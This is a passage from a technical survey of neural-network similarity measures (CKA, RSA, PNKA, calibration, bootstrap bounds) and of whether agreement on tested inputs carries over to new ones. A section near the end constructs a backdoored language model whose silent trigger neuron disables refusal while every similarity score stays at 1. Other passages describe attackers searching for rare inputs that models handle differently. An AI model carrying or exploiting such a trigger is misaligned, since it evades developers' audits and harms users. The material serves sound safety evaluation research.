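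Experiments support the theory. In simulations with random networks, raising the input dimension from 10 to 1,000 did not worsen the estimates when samples were large. For trained image networks, the error fell similarly on images like the training data and on images from another collection.

The guarantee has two limits. The constant $C$ depends on the fourth power of the neurons' activations, so it could be enormous for language models with massive activations. The theorem also covers CKD, not CKA. In the same experiments, how CKA's variance depended on the numbers of inputs and neurons differed greatly between settings.

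### Setting the zero point by shuffling

The shuffled scores that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses to define chance can also correct inflated scores, whatever the similarity index. From at least 200 shuffles, the researchers find a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated views would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

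A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. In the example with 300 prompts, the raw score was 0.949 and the chance level was 0.932. The threshold is only slightly higher than the chance level, so the calibrated score is about $0.017/0.068$, or 0.25, which matches the population value.

Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting only the highest score also inflates the result, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance. To correct for this, the method applies the same shuffle to all the layers and finds the highest score again. It repeats this with different shuffles and compares the original maximum with the shuffled ones.

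The researchers used this method to recheck the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. The evidence for it included rising similarity between image models and language models. The researchers reanalyzed 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 images with accompanying text. For each index, the table gives the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability.

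| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last index measures the fraction of each input's ten nearest neighbors that are the same in both models. Its chance level is $10/1023$, or about 0.01, regardless of layer width. Because this index kept its trend, the paper proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative: models agree increasingly on which inputs are close to each other, but do not converge on the overall geometry. For linear CKA, a correlation of 0.45 is still substantial, so the unbiased version gives stronger evidence against global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also cautions that the two kinds of index differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they measure local or global structure.

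*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that plain CCA cannot determine whether representations converge, because it makes convergence nearly trivial when layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

All 204 pairs of models remained more similar than chance with either type of index. This is very weak evidence for a safety argument, because the two views could have something in common while still placing a substantial share of the inputs differently. Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a test set has ten rewordings of each question, the developer needs to keep each group together when shuffling.

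### What resampling the inputs can generalize to

Calibration shows what score to expect by chance, but not how much the score would change with a new sample of prompts. Schütt and colleagues estimate this variation for RSA with the bootstrap described earlier. When the stimuli are a random sample, the estimated uncertainty applies to the population they came from.

Ignoring this source of uncertainty can lead to false conclusions. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good at predicting brain activity over 1,000 stimuli, then ran simulated experiments on smaller samples of those stimuli. Tests that accounted only for differences between subjects falsely indicated that one model was better in up to 60% of experiments. Adding subjects made the problem worse because it reduced the estimated uncertainty about a difference that came from the choice of stimuli. Tests that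 also resampled the stimuli kept the error rate below the intended 5%. Similarly, a developer who runs the same 300 prompts on more and more models learns little about how the results would change with other prompts.

The bootstrap supports conclusions only about the population that the tested inputs represent. If all the tested prompts are about programming, the uncertainty estimate applies to programming prompts, and medical questions could give a very different score. The bootstrap also cannot support a conclusion about a single stimulus, because RSA can assess a model only on a whole set of stimuli.

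Resampling cannot reveal rare inputs that the original sample missed. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none, and then no resample will include one either. For CKD, the bootstrap is also unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero, which is what a developer hopes for when checking that two versions of a model are the same. *Centered Kernel Distance* therefore recommends other tests, such as shuffling, for that case.

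### From an average to a fresh input

A population average does support one useful conclusion about an input that nobody has tested. Suppose each input $x$ has a discrepancy $d(x)$, which is zero if the two views agree on that input and larger the more they disagree. (A later section explains how to build such scores.) Let $a$ be the average discrepancy in the population. If a share $q$ of inputs has a discrepancy of at least $t$, those inputs alone contribute at least $qt$ to the average, so $qt$ cannot exceed $a$. This gives Markov's inequality:

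$$\Pr\big(d(x)\ge t\big)\le \frac{a}{t}$$

If the average discrepancy is 0.05, a developer can say, before seeing the next randomly drawn prompt, that its discrepancy has at least a 90% chance of being below 0.5. This bound cannot be improved without more information, because the average would also be 0.05 if 10% of inputs had a discrepancy of 0.5 and the rest had none.

We can calculate the average discrepancy $a$ from population CKA. We scale the similarities in each view so that their average square is 1, and define $d(x)$ as the average squared difference between $x$'s similarities to other inputs in the two views. As in the earlier calculation for tested inputs, the average of $d(x)$ is then $2(1-\mathrm{CKA}_P)$, so a population CKA of 0.975 gives $a = 0.05$. If an input's own similarities also have an average square of 1, a discrepancy of 0.5 means that they differ between the views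 by about 71% of their root-mean-square size.

The developer has to use the population value here. In the simple case with 300 prompts and 4,096 neurons, an ordinary CKA of 0.975 corresponds to a population CKA of only about 0.63. The average discrepancy is 0.73, so the bound for a threshold of 0.5 is more than 100% and rules nothing out.

Even an unbiased estimate has sampling error. If discrepancies can only range from 0 to 1, and a developer measures an average of 0.05 on 1,000 independent random inputs against a fixed reference, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound for averages) gives 95% confidence that the population average is below about 0.089. The upper limit on the share of inputs with discrepancies of 0.5 or more then rises from 10% to about 18%.

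A developer who has the individual discrepancies can get a much tighter bound by counting. If none of 1,000 random inputs reaches 0.5, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of inputs in the population do. Markov's inequality is mainly useful when only the average is available.

### When the new inputs come from somewhere else

The bound assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the tested ones. Suppose they come from a different distribution $Q$, but no kind of input is more than $B$ times as common under $Q$ as it was under $P$. The number $B$ is a bound on the density ratio. The average discrepancy under $Q$ is then at most $Ba$, so

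$$\Pr_Q\big(d(x)\ge t\big)\le \frac{Ba}{t}$$

If medical questions made up 1% of the tested population but make up 5% of the prompts after release, $B$ is at least 5. With $B = 5$, the limit in the example rises from 10% to 50%. At $B = 10$ it reaches 100%, so the developer can no longer rule out that every new input has a large discrepancy.

Usually the developer does not know $B$. Comparing how often broad topics appear is not enough to determine it, because the medical questions users ask after release may differ from those in the test. No finite $B$ exists if users send any kind of prompt that had no chance of appearing in the tested population.

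The same problem arises when the developer knows something about a prompt. Suppose at most 10% of all prompts have a large discrepancy, and 1% of prompts ask about a particular poison. Every prompt about that poison could then have a large discrepancy. Once the developer sees that the next prompt is about the poison, the 90% assurance no longer applies to it.

In the extreme case, someone chooses a single prompt. All of the probability under $Q$ is on that prompt, so $B$ is at least one divided by the prompt's probability under $P$. If that probability is one in a billion, $B$ is at least a billion and the bound is useless.

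An attacker needs only one input with a large discrepancy. If 10% of prompts have a large discrepancy, an attacker who tries random prompts will find one after ten attempts on average. If the share is one in a million, the search takes a million attempts on average, which may be feasible for an automated attack. An attacker who knows what to look for could need far fewer. Ordinary users can search in a similar way without meaning harm, for example by rewording a refused request until the model answers it.

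## Whether agreement on one input set carries over to another

The bound for a shifted population depends on a density ratio that developers rarely know. A more direct approach is to compare the same networks on several input sets and check whether the similarity scores stay similar. Researchers have done this, and their results appear to conflict. Some found pairs of networks that match closely on one set and hardly at all on another, while others found that the ranking of model pairs by similarity changes little between sets.

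### Birds and bicycles, dogs and airplanes

*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each item has only two features. Dataset A contains birds and bicycles, with one cluster of 50 items around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1). Dataset B contains dogs and airplanes, clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8). Each of two systems applies its own fixed function to both datasets. In the first system, the similarity of two items depends on the distance between them (an RBF kernel). In the second, it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin (a cosine kernel).

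The two systems agree on dataset A. The cluster centers are 9.9 units apart, so the first system treats birds and bicycles as dissimilar. The centers also lie in different directions, with a cosine of about 0.25, so the second system does the same. The two tables of similarities are highly correlated even though the systems compute very different functions. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect.

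On dataset B, the centers are again 9.9 units apart, but (1, 1) and (8, 8) lie in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. The first system still separates the two clusters, but the second no longer separates their centers. The correlation between the tables is now low, although neither function has changed. The paper calls this dependence on the dataset a modulation effect.

The two systems can disagree on a single new item. Suppose a developer has compared them only on dataset A, and the next item is at (0.5, 4). The second system gives it a similarity of 1 with an item at (1, 8), because both lie in the same direction. The first system, with a bandwidth of 1, gives the same two items a similarity of 0.0003. The developer could not have predicted this disagreement from the high score on dataset A, because distance and direction happened to vary together in those 100 items.

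### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then looked for the same effects in trained networks. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and measured the distance between its activations for each pair of classes. They then copied the dataset and added one pixel to each image, in a location set by the image's class. They chose the ten locations so that the distances between them followed the distances between classes in the normal network, with a rank correlation above 0.90. For example, if the normal network's activations for cats were close to those for dogs, the cat pixel would be near the dog pixel.

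A second network, trained on the altered images, learned to rely on the pixel. It classified images perfectly with the pixel present and did about as well as guessing without it, while the normal network was equally accurate either way. The RSA score between the two networks was low on the original images, but on images with the pixel it was about as high as between two normally trained networks.

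The researchers also trained networks on images whose pixel locations did not follow the normal network's distances. These networks had much lower RSA scores with the normal network, even when the pixel was present. The high score therefore came from the layout of the pixels, not from shared visual features. The RSA comparison used only 50 images, five especially typical ones from each class. This selection may have made the match between classes clearer than in a random sample.

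If a developer tested only images with the pixel, both networks would classify them well and their RSA score would be high. Given a new photograph without the pixel, the normal network would probably still recognize the object, but the other would be right only by chance.

Brain recordings gave similar results. The researchers took recordings from macaques viewing 3,200 images in eight categories, then added a small patch to each image. Categories that produced more similar brain activity had patches closer together. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a normally trained network did. Without the patch, its similarity score was low.

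In a final experiment, the researchers placed the pixels without using any brain data. They followed only the natural hierarchy of six categories, putting pixels for living things close together and pixels for faces closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. The resulting networks matched recordings from people as well as a normal network did, and random placement lowered the score significantly. Colors and textures in ordinary photographs may follow the same hierarchy, so a misleading feature could have such a layout by accident. But since the researchers inserted the misleading features themselves, the experiments cannot show how many published scores have this problem.

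### How similarity among the inputs raises the score

Two images that look alike tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. Part of the similarity score therefore depends on how alike the inputs are, and can change with a different input set.

A simple model shows how large this part can be. Let $K^0$ be the table of similarities among the raw inputs, centered and scaled to length 1. Suppose each network's Gram matrix, also centered and scaled to length 1, is

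$$\sqrt{s}\,K^0+\sqrt{1-s}\,R$$

where $R$ is the network's own contribution, at right angles to $K^0$. If the two networks' contributions are also at right angles to each other, the CKA between the networks is exactly $s$. They would score 0.9 on a dataset with $s = 0.9$ and 0.4 on a dataset with $s = 0.4$, although their own contributions are unrelated in both cases.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrate the problem on 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to the weights of a trained one. In the first layer, the CKA between the random networks was 0.99, compared with 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. To correct for the inputs, they subtract from each Gram matrix $K$ the part that input similarity predicts:

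$$dK = K-\hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

This is an ordinary linear regression of one table on the other. They then adjust $dK$ to make it a valid Gram matrix again and compute CKA as usual. The corrected score was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order. With so few images, small-sample inflation could account for part of each of the four numbers.

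The correction also helped in a larger test of distinguishing 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 trained pairs. Ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. In the last two blocks, neither version identified any.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether similarity on one input set predicts behavior on another. They trained 50 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and used the one most accurate on corrupted images as a reference. If similarity carried over, networks more similar to the reference on clean images should also have been closer to it in accuracy on corrupted images, but the average rank correlation was only 0.139 for CKA and 0.145 for the corrected version. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021),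 which introduced this kind of test, also found that CKA did not track errors on unfamiliar data well, and suggests that CKA may not be sensitive enough to detect moderate differences between representations.

The correction removes only similarity that is visible in the raw inputs and has a linear effect on the Gram matrix. It would do little about the added pixel, because one pixel barely changes the overall similarity of two images. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Dujmović and colleagues warn that regression may not prevent false conclusions when researchers do not know which features are misleading.

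### Predicting the response to a new input

The first version of that paper quotes a warning about new stimuli from Haxby, Connolly and Guntupalli's (2014) review of methods for decoding information from brain activity. They wrote that RSA does not allow researchers to predict one subject's response to a new stimulus from other subjects' responses to it.

RSA uses only the distances between activations, and many arrangements of activations have the same distances. Suppose three tested stimuli lie along a line in two subjects' activity spaces, with the same unequal spacing, so that their RSA score is 1. A new stimulus then produces a response in the first subject that lies two units to one side of the line. The score doesn't show that the new response's distances to the tested ones will match in the second subject. Even if they do match, the second subject's response could lie two units from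 the line in any direction.

Researchers can make predictions if they keep more than the score. Anderson, Zinszer and Raizada (2016), in *Representational similarity encoding for fMRI*, predict how a person's brain will respond to a new word. They start with a list of numbers describing the word, taken from statistics of how people use it in text, and correlate it with the lists for words that the person has already seen. The predicted response is a weighted average of the recorded responses:

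$$\hat b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,b_i}{\sum_i |r_i|}$$

Here $b_i$ is the recorded response to word $i$ and $r_i$ is that word's correlation with the new word. The researchers tested the method on scans of nine people who had seen 60 nouns, leaving out two nouns at a time, and found it about as accurate as standard regression.

This partly addresses the warning, but the method requires the full recorded responses and a separate description of the new word. Its prediction is also always a mixture of recorded responses, so if a neuron was silent for every recorded word, the method predicts that it will be silent for the new one.

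### When matching outputs imply matching representations

A developer might hope that two models with nearly identical outputs must also have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examine this idea in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They consider models that assign each possible label or next token $y$ the probability

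$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the final-layer representation of input $x$ and $g(y)$ is a vector of weights for $y$. Many classifiers and language models have this form.

If two such models give the same probabilities for every input, an established theorem says that their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, so $f(x) = Af'(x)$ for all $x$. The theorem requires $f$ and $g$ to vary in every direction of the space. To see why it holds, choose a reference label $y_0$. The formula for the probabilities gives

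$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

When the probabilities match, the left-hand side is the same for both models. With enough different labels, we can solve these equations for $f(x)$, and the matrix $A$ depends only on the two models' weights $g$.

The equations for one input use only the probabilities for that input. If the models agree on every tested prompt but give different probabilities for a new one, the map $A$ that relates their representations of the tested prompts will not relate those of the new prompt. The theorem therefore can't extend agreement to an input whose outputs nobody has compared. It also covers only the final layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending such results to earlier layers as an open problem.

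They also prove that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference between probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. They construct a model whose inputs form one cluster per label, then create a second by rearranging the clusters and the corresponding weight vectors. Both models favor the same label for each input, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As the weight vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to that label, and the divergence approaches zero. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

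A stricter distance, which compares log probabilities and so also counts differences on very unlikely labels, does provide a guarantee. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representation has $M$ dimensions, a measure of the dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires $\epsilon$ to be below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.00012 for a layer with 4,096 neurons.

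Trained networks can also perform alike with different representations. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. In one, the truck cluster was between the automobile and ship clusters, and in the other it was between the automobile and horse clusters. The KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so this is stronger evidence about networks that perform alike than about networks that assign similar probabilities. The networks' final representations also had just two dimensions, and wider networks learned more similar representations on artificial data, so the problem may be milder in large models.

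### Rankings that hold across datasets

There is also evidence that some comparisons carry over. Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Comparisons*, compared networks on unfamiliar data and on narrow parts of the training data, such as a single class. The similarity scores changed, but their relative order changed little "for reasonable datasets". If model B was more similar to model A than to model C on one dataset, this was usually true on another. They conclude that similarity measures are promising for analyzing models in real use.

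*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tests this on a larger scale, with 64 image models and 23 datasets. The researchers computed the CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, which gives 2,016 scores per dataset. They then correlated the scores for each pair of datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A correlation of 0.756 means the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on the other.

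Consistency depended mainly on the training objective, meaning the task that a model learned during training:

| Training objective | Similarity scores across datasets |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised (learning from images without labels) | Most consistent |
| Image-text (matching images with descriptions) | High within the group, but less consistent with supervised models |
| Supervised (predicting labels) | Least consistent |

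Architecture and model size mattered less. The researchers suggest that labels and descriptions tie a model's representation to particular categories, so the similarities change when a dataset lacks those categories. Alternatively, they note, the layers they used for self-supervised models may be further removed from the models' task behavior.

Photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images gave rankings of model pairs that disagreed with those from almost every other dataset. The similarity scores were least stable for pairs with middling similarity. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA, so good performance did not require similar representations. The paper concludes that similarities between pairs of models "rarely transfer" from one dataset to another, even though their order is largely consistent.

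These results are compatible with the modulation effect, because the ranking of model pairs can stay the same even when their scores change a lot. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one dataset and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on another. The correlation between the two lists is 1, but the pair that was nearly identical on the first dataset is only moderately similar on the second. A stable ranking is useful for choosing which models to compare further, but a developer who needs to know whether two models still match on new data has to look at the new scores.

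A CKA score on new data can sometimes warn of a failure. In *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023) used CKA to compare the layers within networks that estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps. One network predicted the density of matter with an $R^2$ of 0.99 (1 is perfect) on maps from the simulator used in training, but only 0.16 on maps from another simulator. Its layers were much more similar to each other on the unfamiliar maps. A second network, which used a different kind of map, kept its $R^2$ of 0.99 on a new simulator, and the similarity between its layers hardly changed.

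The network that failed had high CKA on the unfamiliar data because its layers barely transformed that data. But the change of simulator also seemed smaller for the second network, which could explain both its accuracy and its stable CKA map. As in the heart-rate study, each result describes a whole dataset and does not identify which input maps the network fails on.

Even a perfectly stable ranking of model pairs puts almost no limit on how differently two models can process a single input. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, moving one request to the wrong side changed CKA by 0.0004. The differences in CKA between model pairs in these studies are usually far larger, so the ranking would stay the same. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* found such variation between inputs in practice. It mixed altered images into a test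 set, and two networks with different starting weights agreed less on the altered images than on the originals.

### Two networks that differ only on a trigger

As an earlier example showed, adding a neuron that is silent on every tested request leaves CKA at exactly 1. Suppose such a neuron is the only addition that turns a language model $M$, which refuses harmful requests, into a second model $M'$. The neuron's activation is

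$$h(x)=\max\big(0,\;t(x)-\theta\big)$$

where $t(x)$ measures how closely prompt $x$ matches a secret phrase. The threshold $\theta$ is higher than $t(x)$ for any prompt without the phrase. When the phrase appears, the neuron becomes active, and later layers use its signal to switch off the refusal.

On any set of prompts without the phrase, whatever their topic, RSA is also exactly 1, and so is CCA when there are enough prompts for the score to be meaningful. Any third model has the same CKA with $M$ as with $M'$ on every such set. A study could therefore find perfect agreement between $M$ and $M'$ on all 23 of its datasets, and the next prompt could still contain the phrase.

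A better index would not solve this problem. Apart from the silent neuron, the two models have the same activations and answers on the tested prompts, so any statistic computed from them is also the same. A developer might notice the silent neuron or find the trigger by examining the weights, but neither method uses a similarity score.

More testing helps only if it includes the phrase, and random samples usually miss a rare one. To extend agreement to a particular untested input, a developer needs an assumption about how quickly the activations can change. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the activations of two models with matching neurons. Suppose they differ by at most $\delta$ on a tested input $x_i$, and that neither model's activations can change by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Then for a new input $x$,

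$$\|f(x)-f'(x)\|\le\delta+2L\,\|x-x_i\|$$

This bound applies to a single input, but using it requires knowing the difference on the tested input, which a dataset-level score does not provide. The bound is also weak against triggers. Adding a three-word phrase may move a prompt only a short distance, so $L$ has to be large enough to allow for the sudden change in $M'$. The bound then allows an equally large difference on any new prompt that is equally far from the nearest tested one, whether or not it contains the phrase.

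## Turning the indices into scores for single inputs

The Gram matrices behind CKA have one row per input, and CKA sums over the rows. Several researchers have proposed scores that keep the rows separate.

### One row at a time

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, introduced pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). (This is the first version of the paper on fairness interventions cited earlier.) Row $i$ of the centered Gram matrix $K'$ lists how similar input $i$ is to every input in the first view, and row $i$ of $L'$ does the same for the second. PNKA is the cosine between these two rows:

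$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i = \frac{\sum_j K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\|K'_i\|\,\|L'_i\|}$$

Here $\|K'_i\|$ is the length of row $i$. The score is 1 if the rows are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotations and overall changes of scale.

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the numerators of PNKA over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by the lengths of its rows gives

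$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{PNKA}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\|K'_i\|\,\|L'_i\|}{\|K'\|_F\,\|L'\|_F}$$

CKA is therefore a weighted sum of PNKA scores. Each input's weight depends on the lengths of its rows, and the weights add up to at most 1. If all the rows within each view have the same length, CKA is the average PNKA score.

In the earlier example, one of 1,000 requests moved from the harmful side to the harmless side. Its PNKA is −0.998, close to the minimum of −1, and the other 999 requests each score 0.998. Each request has a weight of only about 0.001, so CKA is still $0.999\times0.998-0.001\times0.998$, or 0.996.

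The weights also explain how one outlier could raise CKA from 0 to 0.99. In that example, the two views were unrelated on 1,000 ordinary requests and shared one request with an activation of 100. The shared request has a PNKA of 1 and 98.9% of the total weight, while the ordinary requests score about 0.09. The average PNKA is also about 0.09, which describes the set much better than a CKA of 0.99.

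An input's PNKA score still depends on the other inputs in the set. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 requests change sides, 300 harmful and 300 harmless. The requests that moved score 0.2, and the 400 that stayed score −0.2. PNKA measures whether an input has kept its position relative to the others, so when most of them change sides, the ones that stay score lower.

Wide layers inflate PNKA as they do CKA, because each row includes the input's similarity with itself. For unrelated random activations, PNKA is roughly

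$$\frac{p}{p+n-1}$$

With 300 inputs and 4,096 neurons, that is 0.93. Leaving out each input's similarity with itself before taking the cosine solves the problem.

### What PNKA found in trained networks

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks, a common 18-layer image model, on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. They compared the last layer before the output on all 10,000 test images and averaged the results over three pairs. With 512 neurons and 10,000 images, an image's similarity with itself adds only about 0.05 to the score of unrelated views.

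CKA and average PNKA were both 0.925. Across six combinations of network design and dataset, the two values never differed by more than 0.01, so no small group of images seems to have dominated CKA. The averages don't show that roughly 710 of the images, mentioned earlier, had a PNKA below 0.85.

Low-scoring images were more likely to be misclassified, and the networks disagreed about the labels of most of them. Scores were also lower on altered images, whether Kolling and colleagues blurred them, warped them or added adversarial changes. The adversarial changes targeted only one network in each pair, so they tended to make the two networks' representations differ. An attack that misled both networks in the same way could produce a higher score.

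The researchers also used PNKA to compare GloVe, a method that represents words as lists of numbers, with versions designed to remove gender stereotypes. For one version, GN-GloVe, the words with the lowest PNKA were ones like "waiter" and "waitress", whose meaning includes gender. GN-GloVe had mainly strengthened the gender information in those words, and had done less to remove it from stereotyped ones such as "doctor" and "nurse". An overall evaluation had missed this. In that standard test, GN-GloVe looked successful because it picked a stereotyped pair as the most gendered of four pairs only 1.4% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the original GloVe.

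If a developer used 0.85 as an alarm threshold, it would flag about 7% of ordinary inputs on the CIFAR-10 images. Suppose the model mishandles one prompt in 1,000 and the score flags every such prompt. The developer would then have to examine about 71 false alarms for each real problem.

Each comparison needs its own threshold. Pairs of networks with another common design, VGG-16, had an average PNKA of 0.668 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A threshold of 0.85 would probably flag most ordinary images there.

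### Other scores for one input

The table shows several other ways to score a single input, applied to the example in which one of 1,000 requests changed sides. In this version of the example, the requests on each side vary slightly, and in the same way in both views, so that nearest neighbors are well defined.

| Score | Moved request | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| PNKA | −0.998 | 0.998 |
| Change in CKA when the request is left out | +0.004 | −0.000004 |
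| Share of ten nearest neighbors in common | 0 | 1 or 0.9 |
| Local kernel alignment, neighborhoods of ten | 0.64 | 1 or 0.64 |
| Direct cosine between the two activations | −1 | 1 |

A developer can remove an input, recompute CKA and see how much the score changes. Without the moved request, the two views match perfectly and CKA rises to 1, an increase of only 0.004 but about 1,000 times the change from removing any other request.

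This method measures how much an input influences CKA, not how well the views agree on that input. In the shared-outlier example, the outlier is the only request on which the views match perfectly, and removing it lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0. An input near the average has short rows, so removing it barely changes CKA even if the views disagree on it completely.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses an index that averages the fraction of each input's nearest neighbors that two representations share, so a developer can use each fraction as a score for that input. In Kolling and colleagues' experiments, images with higher PNKA also shared more neighbors.

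This score suits comparisons between different models, which tend to give an input many of the same neighbors. But with ten neighbors, it can take only 11 values. It may also be low for an ordinary input in a dense group, where tiny changes in distance can replace one neighbor with another.

Researchers often compute overlap for each input but keep only the average. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares recorded robot episodes by a model's features for the camera image and instruction, and separately by the robot's movements. It then scores each model with a version of neighbor overlap. Among 12 robot-control models, this score had a correlation of 0.72 with success at simulated tasks. This correlation makes the score useful for choosing a model, but it does not show that the robot is more likely to fail in an episode with low overlap.

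CKNNA is a version of CKA that keeps only the Gram matrix entries for shared nearest neighbors. Researchers normalize it in different ways, and the choice matters a lot for a single input. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of what models forget during further training, divides by the size of the shared entries alone. Suppose we apply the same formula to the row of an input that keeps only one of its ten neighbors. The formula then compares a single pair of similarities and gives a perfect 1 if both have the same sign. If the input loses all ten neighbors, the score is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

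*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* divides by the size of all the neighbor entries in each view, including those the other view doesn't share. An input that keeps one of ten equally similar neighbors then scores about 0.1 before a final centering step. This version is better for checking a single input.

For each input, **local kernel alignment** selects the $k$ nearest neighbors and computes the alignment between the two centered Gram matrices using only entries within that group. *The Confidence Score* (Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt, 2026) describes a version that compares a Gram matrix with class labels and averages the results. Replacing the labels with a second representation gives a score for comparing the two representations.

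The score describes an input's neighborhood more than the input itself. For a group of ten that includes the input, the 10-by-10 matrix has 100 entries, and only 19 involve that input. This is why the moved request still scores 0.64 in the table. Its unmoved neighbors also score 0.64 if their own groups of ten include it, so the developer could not tell which request had moved.

The choice of $k$ can also determine the result. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt give an example with eight items in two classes, whose Gram matrix shows similarity only within four separate pairs. Local alignment with the class labels is 1 for groups of two, but 0.58 when each group contains all eight items. They also report that in earlier work combining local and overall alignment, the choice of settings changed final accuracy by up to 10% on benchmark datasets.

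### Comparing an input directly with its altered copy

When an input and its altered copy are compared at the same layer of one network, the developer can skip the Gram matrices and take the cosine between their activation vectors. Both vectors use the same neurons, so a change of direction is a real change in what the next layer receives.

The same calculation is misleading for two separately trained networks. Suppose each network has two neurons, and whenever the first produces $(a, b)$, the second produces $(-b, a)$. The cosine is 0 for every input, although the second network's activations are the first's rotated by 90 degrees. PNKA is 1 for every input, which is more sensible here because each network has its own next layer. Kolling and colleagues found that the direct cosine between separately trained networks did not rise with the number of shared neighbors.

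Within one network, rotating all the activations by 90 degrees would also leave PNKA at 1, but the direct cosine would show the change.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of measure to study networks for satellite and aerial images. They added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to images and compared each network's activations before and after. Alongside CKA, they recorded the average cosine between the activations for each clean image and its corrupted copy, because the cosine can fall while CKA stays high.

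The results give reason not to treat high CKA as reassurance. Networks trained on satellite or aerial images had an average CKA of about 0.82 between clean and corrupted images, compared with 0.61 for networks trained on ordinary photographs. Yet the satellite and aerial networks made confident mistakes more often. For them, about 14% of images had activations that moved farther than the median and received a wrong label with over 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the networks trained on ordinary photographs.

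The gap between confidence and accuracy also tended to grow more in networks with higher CKA. The correlation was positive for all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but statistically significant for only six. Lehmann and colleagues note that these are only correlations. The network Panopticon had high CKA and the fewest confident mistakes. Still, a developer who relied on CKA to choose a network for cloudy images could easily have chosen one of the most overconfident.

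A few massive activations can keep the direct cosine high, as they do for CKA. If an input and its copy share an activation of 100 in one neuron, and their remaining activations form vectors of length 10 pointing in opposite directions, the cosine is still 0.98. The cosine also ignores length, so it is 1 even when one set of activations is exactly double the other. Recording the distance between the two sets detects this doubling.

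### Making different networks directly comparable

The direct cosine can work across networks if the developer first rotates the networks' activations into a common position. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, do this for many networks at once. They start with the average of all the networks' activations on a set of training inputs, rotate each network's activations to match this average as closely as possible, recompute the average and repeat. They then apply the final rotations to inputs not used to fit them and, for each input, average the cosine over all pairs of networks.

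Saha and colleagues object to PNKA because its scores depend on the rest of the evaluation set and on a particular pair of models. With fixed rotations, the score for a new input does not change when other new inputs are added to the set, but it still depends on the training inputs and the choice of networks.

The rotations made individual images recognizable across 21 image networks. When one network's activations for an image were compared with another network's activations for 5,000 images, the closest match was the same image 64% to 87% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance.

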